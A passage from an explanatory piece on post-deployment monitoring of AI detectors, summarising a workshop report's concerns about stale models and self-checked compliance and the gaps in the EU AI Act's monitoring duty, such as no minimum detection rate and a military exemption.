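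Several of the obstacles it lists apply to learned detectors. True labels are often late, expensive or never available. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and wanted an agreed baseline and a set deviation from it that would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly. An organisation that has not chosen in advance between a reset, a fallback and a shutdown will have to choose while the detector may be missing targets.

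Rao and colleagues also report that companies have little incentive to pay for monitoring or to publish incidents. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies that check their own compliance. These are the views of people who chose to attend, and the report doesn't measure how common each problem is. The report imposes no duties, though it notes that a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, refers to continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

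The EU AI Act of 2024 legally requires providers of high-risk systems, once its rules for them apply, to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. However, the Act sets no minimum detection probability and doesn't specify how many known targets to test. A provider could therefore collect extensive data on alerts and confidence and still not know how many targets its detector misses.

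The US crash-reporting order that covers Tesla records harm only after it has happened. The EU Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its monitoring duty doesn't cover a radar that only a navy uses, even if it covers a civilian version of the same detector.
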